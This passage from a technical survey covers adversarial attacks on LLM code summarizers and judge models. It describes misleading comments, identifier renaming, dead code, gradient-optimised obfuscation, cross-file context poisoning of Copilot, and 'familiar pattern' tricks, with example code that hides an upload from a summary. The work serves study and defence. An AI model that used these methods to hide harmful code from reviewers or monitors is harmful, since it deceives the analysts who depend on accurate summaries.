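sensitivity = mean of 1 − sim(summary before, summary after), over behaviour-changing edits.

Here sim is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, which a separate language model scores from 0 to 1. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, on code that each model had written itself. Robustness was about 0.9 and sensitivity about 0.1. In one case, they negated both conditions in a function that tests for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama still described it as a test for primes.

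Part of this low sensitivity may come from the measure. A correct update to a summary can be as small as adding the word "never", and two sentences that differ by one word tend to have a high similarity whatever the word is. The same experiment also shows why harmless edits are needed as a control. When the models predicted function names instead, they seemed much more sensitive to changes in behaviour, but most of that apparent sensitivity was instability. The name changed after 54% of the behaviour-changing edits to Java code and 38% of the harmless ones, and for Python the figures were 59% and 52%.

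Neither property guarantees a true summary. A model that summarizes all code as "Processes data" is perfectly robust, and so is one that leaves the upload out of its summary of `save_settings` both before and after an edit.

Some edits also preserve a function's behaviour but justify a different summary. Zhou and colleagues describe a function `avg_velocity` that divides `distance` by `time`. Renaming these to `density`, `mass` and `volume` leaves the division unchanged, but a person would reasonably describe the function differently. ACCENT therefore chooses only related names. Even a robust summarizer can't always be expected to give the same summary after renaming, because the names may be the only indication of a calculation's purpose. Renaming would not justify omitting that code sends a file to a remote address, however, because the data leave the computer whatever the programmer calls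 them.

### Errors that nobody provoked

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity with human readers instead of similarity scores. They altered what a program does with small changes, called mutations, which deleted, repeated or moved a statement, changed a constant, or replaced an operator such as "greater than". The model then explained the original and the mutated program in separate sessions. It passed if a person comparing the two explanations could identify the mutation.

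The study covers 624 such evaluations on 62 programs. The first 324 used 12 programs that the researchers created with GPT-4, with the mutations spread evenly over the beginning, middle and end. Two researchers independently classified every pair of summaries in this set and agreed on 96.6%. The other 300 used 50 programs written by people, with three mutations each, and tested GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.2 on identical code. Only one researcher classified the pairs in this second set.

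| Programs | Model | Mutations | Identifiable from the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single function | GPT-4 | 81 | 76.5% |
| Single class | GPT-4 | 81 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | GPT-4 | 81 | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multi-threaded | GPT-4 | 81 | 17.3% |
| Human-written, mostly single functions | GPT-4 | 150 | 49.3% |
| Human-written, mostly single functions | GPT-5.2 | 150 | 85.3% |

In the first experiment, program size made a statistically significant difference to whether GPT-4 passed, but the kind of mutation and its position did not. The median program was 60 lines long where GPT-4 passed and 116 lines long where it failed.

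GPT-4 failed in two ways. Some summaries were too general to mention the changed detail, and others described the program that the code resembled. After the researchers deleted the step that advances an index in merge sort, a standard sorting method, GPT-4 still reported that the index advanced. In another program, a function printed customers' names and wallet balances. The mutated version printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 described wallet balances. This suggests that an attacker who controls the text inside a program could use it to mislead the summarizer.

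GPT-5.2 did far better, and in more than 48% of the cases it passed, it described the mutation as a bug. It still missed 22 of 150 mutations, 12 of which changed whole statements. The programs were short, and many followed well-known patterns, so a mutation often stood out as a mistake. Khatib and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 on the larger programs on which GPT-4 had done poorly. They expect it would do worse there, but still better than GPT-4.

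The 22 misses include some vague summaries that are true of both versions, because the test's rules count these as misses along with false summaries. A pass is also limited evidence, because the person doing the comparison had both summaries side by side, while a security analyst gets only one.

Ordinary mutations, which nobody chose to fool a model, provide a baseline for attacks that change a program's behaviour. Suppose someone hides a small harmful change in each of 100 programs, and 40 of the summaries fail to mention it. If summaries also miss 15 of 100 ordinary mutations of the same size, the attacker's skill accounts for at most 25 of the 40 misses. For an attack that only renames identifiers, the baselines are the error rates on unmodified code and on code with a control edit.

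Errors a summarizer already makes are as useful to an attacker as errors the attacker causes, so an attacker with access to the summarizer can look for existing errors first.

### Models as judges

Khatib and colleagues had people judge the summaries because they considered BLEU unreliable for this purpose, but reading hundreds of pairs of summaries is slow. Judge models are faster, and Crupi and colleagues tested them against human ratings. Nine people with degrees in computing rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three people rating each one, and five models then rated the same summaries.

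The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When rating the adequacy of a summary's content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the human raters was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, compared with 0.81 and 0.69 among the humans themselves. GPT-3.5 scored below 0.2, and the CodeLlama models showed no real agreement with the humans (two of them gave almost every summary a 4). Newer judges seem to do at least as well on ordinary documentation. Farjana and colleagues describe a study in which scores from GPT-5 and Claude 4 had correlations of 0.59 to 0.84 with human scores.

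A judge model's agreement with people about quality doesn't show how well it detects false statements. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes a summary that people marked down to 2.75 for needless detail, a fault unrelated to truth, while the judge model praised its complete coverage. A rubric in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) has the judge start at 100 and deduct 5 points for each error, 2 for each grammatical mistake and 3 if the summary is incomplete. A summary of `save_settings` that left out the upload could score 97, while one that mentioned it but had two grammatical mistakes could score 96.

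*ReFEree* (2026) checks in fine detail only for statements that are inconsistent with the code. It doesn't need a reference summary, and it deliberately leaves out completeness. It can help detect invented features, but it would find no inconsistency in an accurate but incomplete summary such as "Writes the settings to a file". Completeness may also be harder to judge. In another study that Farjana and colleagues review, on 25 C and C++ functions, GPT-4o agreed with experts 94.6% of the time on whether a summary was trivial and 72% of the time on whether it was sufficient.

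The text that misled the summarizer may also mislead a judge that reads the attacked code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this for judges that decide whether code solves a given problem, rather than whether a summary is accurate. They took 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of five programming languages and made changes that don't affect what the code does. Comments that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java solutions from 86.5% to 59.8%. A comment declaring the code correct made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient, reducing the share of incorrect Java solutions it recognised from 84.8% to 65.5%. Meaningless variable names also made that model more lenient towards incorrect code. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the bias.

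These judges date from 2024, and later ones may be harder to mislead. But if a false comment misleads both the summarizer and the judge, the judge will mark the false summary as correct, and the measured ASR will be too low where the attack is strongest.

When an edit preserves behaviour, researchers can simply give the judge the original code, which behaves the same and contains none of the attacker's text. Some of that text may still reach the judge if the summarizer copies it into the summary, so researchers should also have people mark a sample of attacked summaries and compare their marks with the judge's. Khatib and colleagues recommend such a comparison before anyone replaces their human readers with a model.

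### A checklist of behaviours

Most of these difficulties come from asking how good a summary is overall. It is easier to check which of the program's behaviours the summary reports. Before the attack, the experimenters list what a truthful summary of the original code must mention, and run the program to confirm each item. A summary of `save_settings` must mention that it writes the settings to a file and that it sends a copy to a remote address. The summary may leave out the conversion to text, which is a detail.

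A scorer then marks each item as reported, missing or contradicted, and lists any claim the code does not support. The table applies this method to the summaries used so far.

| Summary | Writes a file | Sends a copy | Unsupported claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stores user preferences on disk, then uploads them elsewhere." | Reported | Reported | None | Correct |
| "Writes the settings to a file." | Reported | Missing | None | Omission |
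| "Writes the settings to a file and never sends a copy to a remote address." | Reported | Contradicted | None beyond the denial | False denial |
| "Encrypts the settings, writes them to a file and sends a copy to a remote address." | Reported | Reported | Encryption | Invention |
| "Checks the settings for errors and reports the result." | Missing | Missing | Checking, reporting | False purpose |
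| A statement that the model cannot describe the code | Missing | Missing | None | Refusal |

Only the true paraphrase, which BLEU ranked last, passes the checklist. The marks also fit the label-based formula for ASR. If the attacker wants to hide uploads, each upload that the summary reported before the attack but omits or contradicts afterwards counts as a success. Refusals need a separate count. The same checklist works for unmodified code and for code with a control edit, so the baselines are measured the same way.

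Experimenters should choose in advance which item decides whether a summary is wrong, rather than average the items. A summary of a long program might report nine behaviours out of ten and omit only the upload, and a score of 90% would hide that failure, much as BLEU does.

A checklist also makes a judge model's task easier. The judge can answer a question like "Does this summary state that the program sends data to another computer?" by reading one or two sentences, without seeing any code. It needs the code only to look for unsupported claims, and the original version is enough for that.

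Two people may disagree about what belongs on the list. They should settle this before they see any summaries, or they may be tempted to include whatever the model mentioned. Mutations like those of Khatib and colleagues need finer items, such as which element of a list a function returns, but a brief summary may omit these without misleading anyone. Purpose is even harder to score, because the line-by-line account of the Minesweeper program could pass a checklist of operations without identifying the program's purpose. Experimenters who want to score purpose need a separate item for it, and after some renamings, as with velocity and density, the right answer is open to argument.

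## Renamed identifiers and code that never runs

An attacker can leave every operation in `save_settings` alone and still change most of what a reader notices first. This version drops the comment, introduces three new names and ends with a branch that never runs:

```python
def validate_settings(settings, path):
    report = json.dumps(settings)
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(report)
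    requests.post(VALIDATOR, data=report)
    if False:
        print("All settings are valid")
```

If the attacker also changes the names everywhere else they occur, the program writes the same file and sends the same data to the same address as before. A summarizer that relies on the names might return "Checks the settings and reports whether they are valid." It might also return "Validates the settings with a remote service", which indicates that data leave the computer but gives an innocent reason. The names `json.dumps`, `open` and `requests.post` stay unchanged because they come from Python and its libraries, and they are the best remaining evidence of what the function does.

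Models rely on names because names usually describe what the code does. In ordinary code, a function with "save" in its name nearly always saves something, and a model trained on such code learns the association. The dead branch can affect the summary because a language model does not run the program. Its input includes the code under `if False`, and it has to infer from the text that this code has no effect.

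### What misleading names do

A renaming attack removes helpful names and adds misleading ones, and Shen and colleagues measured these two effects separately. They made two versions of each of 600 functions, one with placeholders such as `var0` and one with names from an unrelated "donor" function. Four large models, none newer than 2024, then summarized each version in one sentence. The study scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a reference summary and so shares BLEU's weaknesses. All four models scored lowest with the donor names. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 17.81 to 14.44 with placeholders and to 13.73 with donor names.

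Another of their tests, which doesn't depend on wording, gave the models a function and had them choose the right description from two, the function's own and the donor's.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

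For the last three models, removing the names did almost no harm, but wrong names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-3.5 ended up close to chance. The free-text summaries shifted in the same direction, but less. They resembled the donor's description more than a random one, but resembled the correct description most. This suggests that a typical summary blends the correct description with the donor's, like the validation by a remote service above.

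The function's name seems to matter most. When the researchers replaced a single name, the average ROUGE-L score was 16.78 for function names, 18.49 for parameters and 19.03 for local variables, even though a function's name appeared only about once in its code and a parameter about three times. In another test, they shuffled all the tokens of each function into random order, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 18.75 to 15.04, about the same as its score on intact code with placeholder names (14.97).

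The effect of names also depends on the kind of code. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o score summaries from 0 to 100 on qualities such as how well they captured the program's intent. For whole classes, obscuring the names cut GPT-4o's own score from 87.3 to 58.7 and that of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 87.7 to 76.7. For solutions to programming contests, GPT-4o lost only about three points, and the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly. Contest programmers use very short names (the median was about two characters, against eight in the classes), so obscuring them removed less information. Their programs also tend to follow algorithms that a model can recognise from structure alone, unlike a function that saves settings.

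Names matter less when a few nearby lines answer the question. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code and asked three models for the type. Placeholder or misleading names changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points. A single line similarly shows whether `save_settings` sends data, so new names may distort a summary of the function's purpose more easily than they hide the upload. An attacker could weaken that local evidence by giving a library function a new local name. When the researchers did this to code that already had placeholder names, every model lost some more accuracy, even compared with a control that added a similar block of dead code.

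The control also shows the effect of dead code whose words were not chosen to mislead. Adding the dead block to code with its original names lowered accuracy at matching code to descriptions by less than one point for three of the models, but by 14 points for GPT-3.5. The block's effect on summary scores ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 2.84 points. To do more damage, an attacker has to choose the words and their positions.

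### Choosing the places and the words

In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021), Srikant, Liu and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem. They used white-box access to attack a small seq2seq model that predicts a function's name from its body.

The researchers use the word *site* for any place in the code that an attacker can edit. A site may be the name of a variable, parameter or field, a true-or-false value that the attacker can write another way, or a point where the attacker can insert a print statement or a branch that never runs. Their example is a tiny function with two variables and three insertion points, so it has five sites. The model correctly predicted the function's name, `foo`, but after the researchers renamed one variable `world` and inserted a statement that prints "set", it predicted `delete`.

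The attacker may edit at most k sites and must choose both the sites and the new word for each. Trying every combination is infeasible, since 20 sites, 10,000 possible words and k = 5 give about 10²⁴ combinations.

To write the problem down, the researchers represent each token Pᵢ as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the word. The variable zᵢ is 1 if the attacker edits site i and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the replacement word in the same format as Pᵢ. The edited program is then

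P′ᵢ = (1 − zᵢ)Pᵢ + zᵢuᵢ, with at most k sites edited.

The new token replaces the original where zᵢ is 1, and the original stays where zᵢ is 0. All occurrences of a variable's name change together, so the program still works.

The attack is untargeted, so it only has to make the correct name y unlikely. The usual measure of this is cross-entropy,

−log p(y | P′),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct name after reading P′. The attacker looks for the z and u that make this quantity as large as possible. (The paper states the same goal as minimising an attack loss.)

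Gradients can guide the search, but only if the quantities can change gradually, and z and u are all-or-nothing. The researchers therefore let them take values between 0 and 1 for the duration of the search. A site can be 30% edited, and its new word can be 60% "set" and 40% "get". No such program exists, but the model can still process the blended numbers. The search then has three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient and move z and u a small distance in the direction that makes the correct name less likely.
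2. Adjust the result to the nearest values that respect the limits, so that z adds up to no more than k and the shares of the words at each site add up to 1.
3. After several rounds, treat the values as probabilities and draw real sites and real words from them.

Adjusting the sites (z) and the words (u) at the same time tended to leave the search stuck at a mediocre solution. It worked better to alternate, improving the sites with the words fixed and then the words with the sites fixed.

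The remaining difficulty is that the loss is jagged. A tiny shift in the blend can send the gradient in another direction, which makes it a poor guide to anything but the immediate surroundings. Srikant and colleagues therefore used the average loss over many slightly different blends:

smoothed loss(z, u) = average of loss(z + μξ, u + μτ),

where ξ and τ are small random shifts and μ, set to 0.01, controls their size. Narrow bumps largely cancel out in the average, while a broad slope survives, so the gradient points towards changes that help over a wider area. In practice, the researchers averaged ten samples at each step and shifted only the words, because shifting the sites added little.

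They tested the attack on 2,800 Python functions that the model had named entirely correctly. Here ASR is the share of words in those names that the model got wrong after the attack.

| Attack | ASR, one site | ASR, five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites, random words | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random sites, optimised words (an earlier attack) | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Optimised sites and words, alternating | 23.16% | 43.53% |
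| The same with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

Choosing the sites well added 3.3 points with one site and 6.0 with five. Smoothing added more, 7.1 points with one site and 8.2 with five. Extra edits soon helped less, and an attacker allowed to edit 20 sites reached only about 60%.

The random edits are a useful control, but a result of exactly zero is surprising, because random renaming in other experiments described earlier changed up to 30% of a model's verdicts and lowered a summarizer's BLEU score by more than a third. The table is good evidence that optimisation helps, but weaker evidence that random edits are harmless.

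### Why the edits also work on larger models

Zhang and colleagues built the smoothed attack with five sites against their 48-million-parameter model and then tried it on much larger ones. Its attack success rate against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two Claude models was about half to two-thirds of its rate against the small model. This is convenient for an attacker, because gradients on a small model take little compute and failed attempts made while developing the attack never reach the target.

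The experiment shows that the edits transfer but does not test why. The most likely explanation is that the models learned from similar material. In public code, a function containing the word "delete" usually deletes something, and small and large models can both learn this association. An edit that exploits it should work on any model that has learned it. This is consistent with the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where the donor names drew all four large models towards the wrong description.

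Other edits probably exploit quirks of the small model's parameters, so there is no reason to expect them to work on other models. In one function that sets up desktop notifications, the attack inserted assignments to variables called `traverse`, `validity` and `evoked`, which don't obviously suggest any particular wrong name. The results from Sun and colleagues described earlier fit this account, since the new names they optimised on one vulnerability detector did little better on others than random names did.

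The format of the code may also have raised the ASR. Zhang and colleagues gave the large models the same text as the small model, which reads Python without line breaks or indentation and with each identifier split into separate words. Python uses indentation to show which statements belong to an `if`, so without it a reader can't always tell where a dead branch ends and the live code resumes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did restore the indentation of one attacked function when the researchers asked them to clean it up. But some of the wrong answers may come from ambiguity that ordinary source files would not have.

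### Print statements written by a model

Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tried an attack that uses a language model instead of gradients to produce the misleading text. The model first supplies the opposite of the function's correct name. The attacker temporarily gives the function this opposite name, inserts print statements with blank messages, and has the model fill them in. The attacker then removes the false name and submits the code for naming. For `save_settings`, the opposite might be "load", and the function would end up with a message about loading that nothing else in the code supports.

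These results are also dated, since the models are from 2023. The task was again to pick the function's name from a list of 500. The ASR was 40.69% for GPT-3.5 and 18.66% for GPT-4 with one inserted statement, and 50.91% and 21.94% with five. The new attack clearly beat the transferred edits on GPT-3.5 but did no better than them on GPT-4. GPT-4's two rates correspond to 125 and 147 wrong names out of 670, so the four additional statements raised the total by only 22.

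Zhang and colleagues report no control with neutral messages, so some of the effect may come simply from adding a print statement. Whether the edit preserves behaviour depends on the standard used. Printing a message doesn't change the function's result, which is enough for many researchers. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which all externally observable effects must stay the same. By that standard, a new message changes the function's behaviour, so a summary that mentions it is correct, although naming the function after the message would still be wrong.

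The same 2026 work uses dead code as a decoy for AI agents, which often search a project for a keyword before deciding what to read. One edit adds text that the program never uses, and another adds a function that it never calls. Both contain the keyword, so they appear in the agent's search results. If a summarizer looks for related code before it answers, a decoy can distract it even when placed far from the function the user asked about.

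### Edits in other files

Many coding assistants automatically collect related code, so a programmer who asks about one function may also send the model code from elsewhere in the project, including code written by other people. In *XOXO* (short for cross-origin context poisoning), Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven assistants and found that none let users view, limit or log the collected code. The attacker is a contributor to the project who edits shared code without changing its behaviour, then waits for a colleague's assistant to collect the edited code.

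The researchers demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot by renaming a shared variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` and asking Copilot to write a search feature. Copilot had written a safe version before the change, but afterwards it wrote one that let users tamper with the database query. GitHub has since fixed this case.

To find such edits automatically, Štorek and colleagues start from simple ones, such as replacing one name with another throughout the code. Each edit has an inverse that undoes it. All possible sequences of edits form a tree, which algebraists call a Cayley graph, with the original code at the root and one more edit at every branching. The tree is far too big to search completely, so the method uses the model's confidence as a guide. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the confidence is the average log-probability

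α(C) = (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The search tries a random sample of single edits and records the model's confidence after each one. If any edit makes the answer wrong, the search stops. Otherwise, it combines the edits in order, starting with the one that left the model least confident. It checks the answer after each addition and skips edits that conflict. If the whole sample fails, the search draws another, until it runs out of queries.

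This works because two edits that each lower the model's confidence usually lower it further when combined. Statistical tests on open models confirmed this on average, but it may not hold for every function.

Much of the success comes from the number of attempts rather than from the guidance. Anthropic's interface does not reveal token probabilities, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was tested with only the random single edits. These still made it write faulty code for 92% of the problems it had previously solved on one benchmark, after 145 queries on average. On the open models, guidance raised the ASR for faulty code by at most 8.79 points.

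Štorek and colleagues reported an average ASR of 83.09% over five tasks and eleven models in the 2025 version of their paper. In a later version, they reported 73.20% over eight models, combining averages of 83.67% for faulty code and 52.26% for code that works but is insecure. The five tasks are two ordinary programming benchmarks, one secure programming benchmark, detecting defects, and recognizing functions that do the same thing. None of them is summarization, which the earlier version mentions only as one of the things that assistants do.

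The 83.09% therefore can't be used as a rate of false summaries. A summary can change by several words and stay true, whereas one wrong character can make a program fail its tests. But the attack can enter the prompt the same way in both tasks. According to the earlier version, assistants that explain code may add the files it refers to. Someone who asks about `save_settings` might also send the file that defines `REMOTE_ADDRESS`, and the surrounding names there could suggest that the address belongs to a backup service.

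### Characters that people cannot see

Some edits change the text without changing its appearance. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no width and letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". A reviewer sees the same word, but the model may receive different tokens. A familiar name then loses some of its associations, much as if the attacker had replaced it with a placeholder. Other characters change the display order of text, so people see a line in a different order from the one the compiler processes.

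Programming languages limit what an attacker can do with lookalike and invisible characters. Python accepts a Cyrillic letter in an identifier but reports an error for a zero-width space there. Comments can contain almost any character. In a string that the program uses, an invisible character may change the program's behaviour.

### Newer models, and people

The summaries scored so far came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Tests on newer models measure related tasks, and their results disagree.

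*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) measured how well models predict the output of a program. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 99.24% of the time with the original variable names and 75.75% with new ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original code but lost less accuracy with the new names. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller OpenAI model, fell only from 97.20% to 93.88%. GPT-5.2's large drop is therefore not typical of strong models. Le and colleagues, who saw drops on a similar task in 2025, suspect that familiar names help a model recall programs from its training data.

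In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), a model had to decide whether an automated restructuring had broken a program. GPT-5.4 was right 93.8% of the time on its first attempt, and behaviour-preserving edits barely affected its performance. The task may explain some of the difference, because names are less useful for detecting broken behaviour. The paper limits its conclusion to the edits it tested.

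*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents, which can work on a problem in several steps. One task was to delete functions that a program can never reach. When the researchers switched off different kinds of transformation in turn, the strongest agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most accuracy from keeping the original variable names. It still relied on those names even though it could work in steps.

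The test on a 2026 model that comes closest to summarization is a small one in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026). Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Opus 4.6 two JavaScript programs with wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. In readable code, the model corrected the names every time, for example by checking the signs in the formulas. Guzmán Lorenzo then scrambled the programs by encoding the names and breaking up the order of the statements, and asked the model to restore them. Wrong names remained in all 13 runs that used the basic request.

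In 15 of the 17 runs on the first program where a wrong name survived, the model's comments still described the operation correctly. For example, a correct comment about repulsion could appear beside a variable called `attraction`. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, the model kept wrong names in 20% of runs on the first program and none on the second. The exact rates mean little because the experiment covered only two programs and used a single scorer, who knew which names were wrong. But since the comments were often right when names were wrong, experiments that score the names a model produces may overstate how often its prose would be false.

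People also make mistakes when names mislead them. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small open models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of short functions. The table shows results for the students and the two most accurate models.

| | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Scrambled control flow |
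|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |

Uninformative names made little difference to the two models or the students. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by about 11 to 12 points and the students' by only 2.5. The students had more trouble with scrambled control flow, in which the program's steps no longer appear in their natural order.

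The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts reason from structure. The difference may also be chance, since 55.6% could be 15 correct answers out of 27. Misleading names did not reliably make the models more confident in their wrong answers either, as confidence rose on 24 tasks and fell on 26. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would fare against the strongest current systems.

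### Is the summary wrong, or the name?

Someone might object that the attacker has made the code itself misleading. If a function is called `validate_settings` but does something else, a summarizer that relies on the name is doing what a sensible colleague would do. Shen and colleagues partly agree. They don't expect people or models to ignore names, which are good evidence of what ordinary code does. A name may also be the only evidence, as in the velocity example or when a snippet calls a function defined elsewhere.

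The placeholder test shows that missing information can't be the whole explanation. With placeholders instead of descriptive names, three of the four models still chose the right description more than 98% of the time, so the code alone was enough for them. With donor names, the same three models chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time because they gave the names more weight than the operations, which had not changed.

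The objection is stronger for a claim about purpose, such as "Validates the settings", than for the upload, which a summary should mention whatever the names are. A summarizer can also address both the name and the code, for example: "Despite its name, this function checks nothing. It writes the settings to a file and sends a copy to a remote address."

How far a reader should trust a name also depends on who chose it. Suppose that in a company's own code, one in a thousand functions with "validate" in their names does something else entirely. A summarizer that always relied on the name would misdescribe the purpose of one in a thousand of these functions. The error rate could be much higher among files that arrive for malware triage, because some of the people who named the functions meant to mislead the reader.

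## Familiar algorithms with a small hidden change

The dead branch in `validate_settings` began with `if False`, so anyone who knows Python can see that its message never prints. An attacker can hide a dead branch better by making it depend on the result of a well-known routine that contains a small error. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *Familiar Pattern Attack*. A model that treats the routine as the usual version will misidentify which branch runs.

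### One missing letter

One of their examples is a function that checks whether a character is a vowel:

```python
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The string should contain the five vowels in lower and upper case, but the lower-case "u" is missing. `is_vowel("u")` returns `False` as a result, but models still treat the function as a check for all the vowels. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to *abstraction bias*. A model processes many versions of common routines in training, so when it recognises one, it tends to answer based on what the routine normally does and overlook the details of the actual code. Another example is a function that finds the nth prime number but subtracts 1 before returning it, so the fifth prime comes out as 10 instead of 11.

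A wrong answer about vowels does little harm by itself. It becomes an attack when something else in the program depends on it. Suppose an attacker adds `is_vowel` to the program and inserts two lines into `save_settings`, just before the function writes the file:

```python
    if is_vowel("u"):
        text = encrypt(text)
```

The condition is always false, so the function still writes and sends the settings as plain text. A model that assumes the condition is true may report that the function encrypts them. The only evidence that it doesn't is a letter missing from another function.

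### The formal definition

Let x be the original program, exec(x) its behaviour when it runs, and f(x) the model's interpretation of it. The attack adds four elements:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A familiar routine that receives a fixed input a and returns v | The correct vowel check, with a = "u" and v = True |
| Δ | A small change to P | Removing the lower-case "u" |
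| P′ = P + Δ | The altered routine, which returns something other than v | The faulty vowel check, which returns False |
| t | The target behaviour, which the model should misjudge | The encryption |

Bernstein and colleagues call P′ a *deception pattern* for the model f if

exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) and f(P′) ≈ f(P).

In words, P′ behaves differently from P, but the model interprets them the same way. The attacker inserts P′ into x together with a condition of the form "if P′(a) = v, do t". The paper writes the resulting program as x ⊕ (P′, t), and it counts as a Familiar Pattern Attack if three conditions hold:

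1. exec(x ⊕ (P, t)) ≠ exec(x). With the correct routine, t would run and the program would behave differently.
2. exec(x ⊕ (P′, t)) = exec(x). With the altered routine, the program behaves as it did originally.
3. f(x ⊕ (P, t)) ≈ f(x ⊕ (P′, t)) ≠ f(x). The model interprets the program the same way with either routine, and this interpretation differs from its interpretation of the original.

The edit therefore preserves the behaviour of `save_settings`, even though the added vowel check is faulty. The original had no such check, so nothing in it relied on a correct one.

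The attacker also wants the change to look ordinary. Let R be the share of repeated runs in which the model's interpretation of the attacked program differs from its interpretation of x. Let C be a penalty for how suspicious the change looks, and λ the weight the attacker gives to that penalty. The attacker then looks for a change that makes

R − λC

as large as possible without affecting what the program does. (The paper writes this as minimising R + λC, which, taken literally, would favour attacks that fail.) The value of C depends on the setting. A vowel check might pass unnoticed in a program that processes text, but a careful reviewer would wonder why a function that saves settings needs one. An attacker who expects no human reader can set λ close to zero.

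### Adding phantom logic and hiding real logic

The encryption is an example of what Bernstein and colleagues call phantom logic, code that never runs but that the model treats as active. A summary would then describe behavior the program doesn't have. For instance, an attacker could use phantom logic to make insecure code appear to check its input.

To hide real logic, the attacker reverses the condition. They start with a program that already uploads the settings and move the upload to a branch that runs only if the vowel check fails. The check always fails for "u", so the upload always runs, but a model that predicts the check will succeed would treat the upload as unreachable and omit it from the summary. The three conditions also cover this case, with the uploading program as x, because the correct routine would prevent the upload and the altered one allows it.

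Bernstein and colleagues also describe an untargeted version, in which the model can't easily work out the condition. The model may then mix behaviour from both branches or give conflicting summaries on different runs. They observed this but did not measure how often it happens.

Website owners and programmers could use the same trick against models. Phantom text in a web page would contaminate an AI scraper's copy, and if that text later appeared in someone else's publication, it would be evidence of scraping. Some of the paper's experiments therefore treat the person who misleads the model as the defender.

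### How the researchers found working patterns

The search needs no gradients. It uses a language model both to write the routines and to test them, and it runs the code to establish what each version really does:

1. The model writes a common algorithm as a Python function and adds a call with sample input. The search runs the code and asks the model to predict the output. It keeps the routine only if the prediction is right.
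2. The model makes a small change to the routine. The search runs the new version and keeps it only if the output differs.
3. The search puts the altered routine into a program and asks the model what the program does. The pattern works if the model predicts the result that the correct routine would have produced. Otherwise, the search tries another change, up to a set limit.

Each of these queries runs in a separate session, so the model that judges an altered routine has no record of having altered it. Because the answers can include long chains of reasoning, a judge model extracts and compares the results.

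Bernstein and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts with GPT-4o in each of two settings, one with routines like those in real projects and the other with textbook algorithms, allowing one change per routine. They found 81 working patterns in one setting and 88 in the other. New patterns were still appearing at a steady rate at the end, so a blocklist of known ones would offer little protection. Each attempt cost about one cent, or about 12 cents per working pattern, although the paper's own estimate is two to five cents.

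More than 90% of the attempts failed, so the patterns in the later experiments were the few successes from a long search. Some attempts may have failed because the model detected the change, and others because the original routine didn't run or the change didn't affect the output. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4o misses an error in familiar code. Some routines also seem more vulnerable than others. Checks for vowels and prime numbers were easy to exploit, but attempts on approximations of π often failed.

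### Predicting outputs under attack

The main experiment measured how well models predict a program's output, not how well they summarize the program. Bernstein and colleagues had language models write 50 varied Python functions for tasks such as validating data and processing text. They left out functions whose output the models predicted correctly less than 65% of the time before any attack. They combined each of the 50 with the first ten patterns from the search and ran every combination ten times, which gave 5,000 answers per model.

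The control edit inserts the correct routine and sets the condition so that the program behaves as before. This tests whether the extra routine is too hard for the model to follow.

| Model | Clean code | Correct routine (control) | Altered routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |
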